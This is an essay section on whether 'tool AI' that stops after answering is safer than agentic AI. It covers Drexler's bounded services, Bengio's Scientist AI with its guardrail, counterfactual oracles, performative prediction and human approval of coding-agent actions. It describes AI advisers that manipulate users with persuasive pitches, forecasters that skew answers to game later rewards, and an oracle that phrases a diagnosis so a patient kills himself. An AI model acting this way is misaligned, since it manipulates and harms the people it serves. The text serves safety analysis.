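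### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by thinking about how companies develop software. He proposed that highly capable AI could take the form of many separate services, including services that develop new services, with no single agent in charge. He called this comprehensive AI services.

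His standard example is translation, which turns an input text into an output text and then stops. A translator could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry and still have no goal beyond translating the text it was given.

Many people who worry about AI argue that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that practical tasks are naturally bounded. He also repeats an apparent counterexample from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, but converting all available resources into chess-playing machinery would serve it. Drexler answers that developers also optimise a service for cost and speed, so wasteful activity counts against it. Bounding the task is therefore not enough. The budget must be bounded too,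 and the budget of Karnofsky's prediction function was not.

Drexler accepts that an oracle affects the world through the people it advises, so that the line between oracle and agent "can blur". What matters to him is how developers optimise the advice. Suppose an adviser has two plans to offer:

| | Plan A, described plainly | Plan B, with a slick pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the client if followed | 10 | 6 |
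| Chance that the client follows it | 30% | 90% |
| Expected value of giving the advice | 3 | 5.4 |

An adviser optimised for results recommends plan B with the slick pitch, because 5.4 is more than 3. An adviser optimised for results assuming the client follows the advice recommends plan A, because 10 is more than 6, and it gains nothing from the pitch. Karnofsky's loop works the second way, because it scores each action by what would happen if someone took it. This scoring method is a more precise reason to expect no trickery than the absence of "wants". It applies only if developers build the system this way, and Drexler warns that competition for users favours advice that appeals to them over advice that helps them.

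Drexler's AI services fit Karnofsky's premises only in part. A translation service produces a result and stops. It doesn't change as it works, because developers upgrade it separately. But his services also include agents that act in the world, such as self-driving cars, which keep taking in new data. He expects people to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed matters most, he expects pressure to hand control to machines.

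### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that fit the data, and another takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. This corresponds roughly to the prediction function in Karnofsky's loop, without the step that ranks actions for a user.

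The second part is "stateless", or in Goldin's terms an amnesic machine. Bengio and his co-authors chose this for safety. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three pillars of agency, which are intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Pursuing a goal requires a lasting state that records it, so they design the system without lasting state.

They say a user can undo this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers with other software and feeding in new observations. The whole then becomes an agent, like Tallinn's master program. Their defence is a guardrail, in which the same kind of system estimates the harm a question or answer could cause and withholds the answer if the estimate is too high. They add that technical measures can't remove these risks without laws and treaties.

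Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero's first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's latest paper, addresses what Tallinn said was swept under the rug. It specifies how to train the prediction function so that it doesn't acquire goals. The training data separate facts from claims. If a company has said that its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor assigns a probability to the product being safe. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

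Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose probability of causing a specified harm, even with a guardrail in place, is above a chosen threshold:

```
chance of a dangerous Predictor  ≤  C × R
```

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a complicated harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The theorem proves neither claim, so its value depends on whether they are true.

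The theorem also covers only the Predictor. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor, and cases in which several Predictors interact. So even if every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees nothing about a master program.

Scientist AI is based on Karnofsky's premise that a run ends in a result, and it takes his premise about fixed data further. But the data are fixed only for one training run. People may act on the Predictor's forecasts, and the consequences may enter the dataset for the next version, which creates a feedback loop through the world over several years. Training does not reward any version for influencing that loop.

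A scientist who uses Scientist AI decides what to do with its answer, but when it serves as a guardrail, it passes a number to software that blocks or allows an action. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent might propose installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The Predictor is still transformational, although it is now a component of an agent.

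### Goals, not stopping, in the policy argument

LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky published his essay, defines tool AI as AI built for its creators to use as a tool, rather than an agent that acts and pursues its own goals. The definition doesn't mention stopping. Bengio and his co-authors make the same distinction in their 2025 appeal to researchers, developers and policymakers, though they usually say "non-agentic". LawZero's press statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing its own goals. A law based on this distinction would have to test for goals, which is much harder than checking whether a program has a time limit.

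Bengio also shares Karnofsky's worry about users. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero has appointed a high-profile board to help with decisions about this risk.

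## Are all tools terminating programs, and are all terminating programs tools?

If a tool AI is a transformational system, every tool stops once it has delivered its result. Someone who hopes to make an AI safe by making it stop must also assume the converse, that any program that delivers a result and stops is a tool. Familiar software provides counterexamples to both claims, including Karnofsky's own example.

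### Tools that keep running

A spreadsheet does almost everything Karnofsky asked of a tool. It calculates, displays the results and leaves the decisions to the user. But it stays open all day, and what it displays affects what the user types next. She might enter a price of $12, see a loss and try $15, in an ongoing exchange with no final result.

Google Maps can work the same way. Karnofsky mentioned that a user who likes a route can send it to her phone's navigation app, which keeps running while she drives. If she misses a turn, the app reads her new position, calculates another route and gives another instruction without being asked. Her position depends on which instructions she has followed, so the app is reactive throughout the trip.

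Thermostats and pacemakers also act. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, and the heating changes its next reading. A typical pacemaker waits for a natural heartbeat and sends a pulse to the heart if none arrives in time, and nobody could approve each pulse. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* listed pacemakers, autopilots and trading algorithms as evidence that people will entrust more and more actions to computers.

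Thermostats and pacemakers are tools only in the everyday sense, since a tool in Karnofsky's sense displays an action instead of carrying it out. Spreadsheets and navigation apps are better counterexamples to the claim that all tools terminate, because they keep running but leave the action to a person.

Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that most software doesn't make suggestions. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone approving each change first. People mostly notice the small part of software that shows them things.

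### A string of small transformations

The navigation app is a series of route calculations, each of which takes a position and a map, returns a route and ends. Testers can therefore check the calculations one at a time. But this doesn't show that tools are terminating programs, because any deterministic system whose outputs depend only on its past inputs is a step function in a loop. If that were enough to make something a tool, an always-on personal agent with deterministic steps would be one too.

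Another concession in the defence is that the steps don't determine how the trip goes. Suppose the northern road to a town takes 30 minutes and the southern road 32, so the app sends a driver north. Five minutes later, a traffic jam raises the remaining time to 40 minutes. Turning back and going south would take 37, so the app sends her back. When she reaches the fork, the jam has cleared and the app sends her north again. Each instruction was right when the app gave it, but after ten minutes of driving she is back where she started.

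A narrower defence is that a tool does nothing until a person starts the next step. A spreadsheet usually fits this, because it recalculates when someone edits it. The navigation app doesn't, because it recalculates whenever the car leaves the route. This distinction is useful for predicting what a system will do if everyone walks away, but it concerns what starts each step, not whether the whole interaction ends.

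### Terminating programs that act

Karnofsky's airport program reports that the train is fastest. If a programmer replaces its last line with one that buys a train ticket, the program becomes an agent by his definition, but it still uses fixed data and terminates. So termination doesn't separate Karnofsky's tool from his agent. They differ in whether the output goes to a person or to the ticket office.

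A time limit wouldn't help much here, because a program can do harm in a single step. One that orders 10,000 tonnes of steel instead of 10 may finish in less than a second.

Other programs act only through what people do with their output. Suppose a user asks a language model for a script that deletes old backups every night. The call ends when the model returns the text, but if she schedules the script, it will run every night until someone turns it off. Similarly, a compiler stops after producing a web server, but the server can keep running. One can reply that the user chose to run the script. That is a good reply if she could read the script and see what it would do.

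### When the user can't check the plan

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky is mostly about this condition. He first objects to the loop that tries every possible action. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. A real planner has to search selectively, so the plan it finds depends on the details of its algorithm as well as on what the user asked for.

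Harder problems may require the planner to invent new methods. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. A planner that improved on human methods in such areas would have to do original research and write its own code. Knowing that the program ends with a report would not show us what that code does beforehand.

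The report may also be hard to assess. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation was based on a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but people can't work out for themselves how the protein will fold.

A program that must make the user understand its plan has to choose explanations by their effect on her. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that he will soon die whatever he does, because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which would end the disease at no cost.

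Karnofsky's program as written would not give that answer, because it never compares different reports. The patient's program has a different design, which also optimises the report.

Checking a plan can also be much easier than finding it, and it doesn't always require understanding the plan. Anyone can apply 20 moves to a cube and see whether it is solved. A proof checker can verify a proof that no person would have found. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before anyone takes it. Gwern, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom, notes that some answers are easy to check and that people can check a random sample of the others with more effort.

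That leaves plans whose effects people can discover only by carrying them out, such as a new monetary policy. Displaying such a plan gives the user time to refuse it but may not give her a good reason to accept or refuse it. The summary she sees may leave out the drawback she would care about most, a point Gwern credits to Stuart Armstrong, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky admitted he had not made much progress in defining precisely what people gain by having a person approve a machine's suggestions.

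### A stake in later answers

A system can stop after each answer while its training still gives it an incentive to do well on later ones. Suppose a forecaster answers one question a day for ten days, and its developers score each answer. On the first day, it can give its best estimate or a skewed answer that leads people to act in ways that make later questions easier.

| First answer | Score on day 1 | Score on each of days 2 to 10 | Total |
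|---|---|---|---|
| best estimate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| skewed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 |

If developers train the forecaster on its total reward across answers, they reinforce the skewed answer. The forecaster needs no memory between calls to keep giving skewed answers, because training can build the habit into its weights. If the reward for each answer depends on that answer alone, the best estimate earns 0.8 and the skewed answer earns 0.6.

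Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call the second kind of reward episodic. They consider it crucial for one of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. Without it, the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem. If each supplies five bits of a ten-bit answer, each has 32 possible messages, but together they have 1,024, and some of these combinations may be unsafe even if every short message is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have people check and reward the first answer before asking for the second.

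Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers:

- With some small probability, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic checker waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating its readers cannot increase its reward. It does best by predicting what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

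Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on the profits of 26 invented companies. If people saw a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 would then make 4.2 plus 60% of the prediction.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |

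The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, the profit the company would have made if she had never seen the prediction. The only prediction that comes true when people read it is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, a small neural network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, as the design intends.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the effect with a causal diagram. The actual world no longer influences the oracle's reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as ordinary online supervised learning, as long as each answer stays in a protected system until scoring is finished.

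The problem can return when there are several oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the same market. Each oracle predicts what would happen if people read the other's answer but not its own. In the example above, each would answer 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's answer, which is consistent only if both answer 10.5.

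Rubi and Johannes also point out that it is hard to tell whether an oracle's objective includes later answers. On historical data, its answers don't affect anything, so an oracle whose objective covers only the current question and one whose objective covers all future questions can score equally well. They think ordinary training may well produce the first kind, but they know of no method that guarantees it or tests for it. A developer can find a time limit by reading the code, but can't find out this way which questions the oracle's objective covers.

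### People who read, act and ask again

Even a system with no stake in anything can become part of a feedback loop if people act on its answers and then use the results to update it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer may not repay a loan and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her less likely to repay.

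They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes that results when people act on its predictions. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same whatever θ is. Here it isn't, so they define a model as performatively stable if it makes the best predictions for the outcomes it brings about:

```
θ* is stable if no other θ has a lower expected error on D(θ*)
```

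Developers who retrained a stable model on new outcomes would get the same model back.

Their biased coin example can be applied to a restaurant guide. Suppose that without a guide, 70% of new restaurants in good locations and 30% in poor ones would survive their first year. The guide publishes each restaurant's chance of survival, and diners read it. The survival rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50%, and falls by 2 for every 10 points below. The publisher retrains the guide each year on the previous year's results.

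| Year | Forecast for good locations | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

The forecasts approach 75%, which is stable because a forecast of 75% leads to a survival rate of 75%. The distance from 75% shrinks to a fifth each year because diners' responses move the survival rate by 0.2 points for each one-point change in the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the measure of error is suitably curved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the model. Otherwise it may not converge.

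The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't have the lowest error. If the guide publishes 83% for good locations and 17% for poor ones, about 77% and 23% survive. These forecasts are too extreme, but they make the outcomes more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. A publisher who tried many versions of the guide and kept the one with the lowest error after publication would therefore end up with one with exaggerated forecasts, even though nobody designed it to influence diners.

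The difference is small here, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the two are close under certain assumptions. In both papers, "best" refers only to forecast error. A guide could have a very low error by causing nearly every restaurant in a poor location to close.

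There can also be several stable predictions. If investors trust an oracle enough, a forecast that share prices will rise would come true, and so would a forecast that they will fall. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a purely predictive AI then in effect chooses which prophecy to provide. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor forecasts what would follow from publishing each answer, and separate code chooses among the answers that would come true. People can audit that code, but whoever writes it still helps decide whether the market rises.

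### Gwern's prediction

In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern argues that tools face constant pressure to become agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the time a trading firm takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the firm's speed while the person stays involved. The person may also make the results worse. In chess games between teams of people and computers, the people contributed a great deal at first, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost through human errors, including clicking on the wrong move. Users also mostly want a result rather than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to get to her destination without having to drive.

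The other reason is that agents should be more intelligent. An agent can always do as well as a tool by choosing not to act, and it can do better when acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting helps. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and then became far stronger by playing against itself.

Many of the actions Gwern lists in this second argument are internal to a computation, such as choosing which part of an input to concentrate on or how long to keep calculating. A program can do all of these and still only print an answer. They support Yudkowsky's point that a good tool needs a sophisticated search inside it, but not the claim that it has to act on the world. Collecting new data is different, because a coding agent that runs its own tests learns things it could not reliably work out by thinking longer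 about a fixed input.

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* compares the predictions of Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern. Chat models at first fit Karnofsky's prediction, because they could answer questions on almost any subject and did nothing until someone wrote to them. Then developers put the same kind of model into loops, and Gwern's prediction has quickly come true in programming. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that coding agents now work on over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

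People have also reduced their own part in the loop. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for Pro, Max*, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips requests for permission. Users refuse only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval. Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting users less, and the refusal rate may be low partly because most requests are reasonable. But the gap suggests that people examine a displayed plan and pay much less attention to a long series of small approvals. This gives some support to Karnofsky's preference for a program that reports a plan before anything happens.

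Gwern's prediction has so far held up less well outside programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* sums up in its title the findings of an earlier 2026 study by Anthropic. The study also found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Programming may be unusual, because tests give quick feedback and people can undo most mistakes. Drexler expected specialised services to win economically despite the advantages of agency, and he could still be right about many other industries.

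### Who sets the goal, who acts and who can refuse

If termination doesn't define a tool, the defining feature might instead be that a person sets the goal, that a person carries out the action, or that nothing happens unless a person allows it.

| System | Who sets the goal? | Who carries out the action? | Can a person stop each action before it happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps, one route | the user | the user | yes |
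| Navigation app on a trip | the user | the driver | yes |
| Thermostat | the user | the thermostat | no |
| Airport program that buys a ticket | the user | the program | no |
| Coding agent that asks before each action | the user | the agent | yes |
| Tallinn's "master" program | its programmer | the program | no |

The first criterion doesn't distinguish these systems, because a person sets the goal in every row. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system could acquire goals in training that nobody gave it. The criterion would matter then, but an observer can't easily tell whether this has happened.

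The other two criteria give different answers for the coding agent that asks permission. It carries out its own actions, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but a person can prevent each one. The right to refuse seems closer to what people want from a tool, but the control it gives varies. A user who approves 97% of requests at a glance has less control than the table suggests, and Gwern describes drivers who follow directions without thinking as "appendages" of the app.

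Karnofsky's own criterion, whether a person or the system acts, is the easiest to apply. Combining it with termination gives four kinds of system.

| | Tool: a person carries out the action | Agent: the system carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminating** | Google Maps showing one route; a model call that prints a plan | a program that buys a ticket and exits; a coding agent with a limit on its passes |
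| **Ongoing** | a spreadsheet; a navigation app during a trip; a chat that only gives advice | a thermostat; a pacemaker; an always-on personal agent |

Each of the four boxes contains at least one system, so knowing whether a system terminates doesn't tell us whether it is a tool. Drawing a system's boundary differently can move it between rows, as with a coding agent whose user keeps coming back, but it doesn't change who carries out each action.

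A transformational program offers some protection because it receives all its input at the start and so can't adjust to people's responses during the run. A swindler who can send only one letter has to guess what will persuade the reader, while one who gets replies can try flattery, notice that it failed and try a threat. The protection lasts only until the reader writes back and someone adds her reply to the next input. It also doesn't help if a single letter is persuasive enough, or if the program has already learned in training which letters work on most people.
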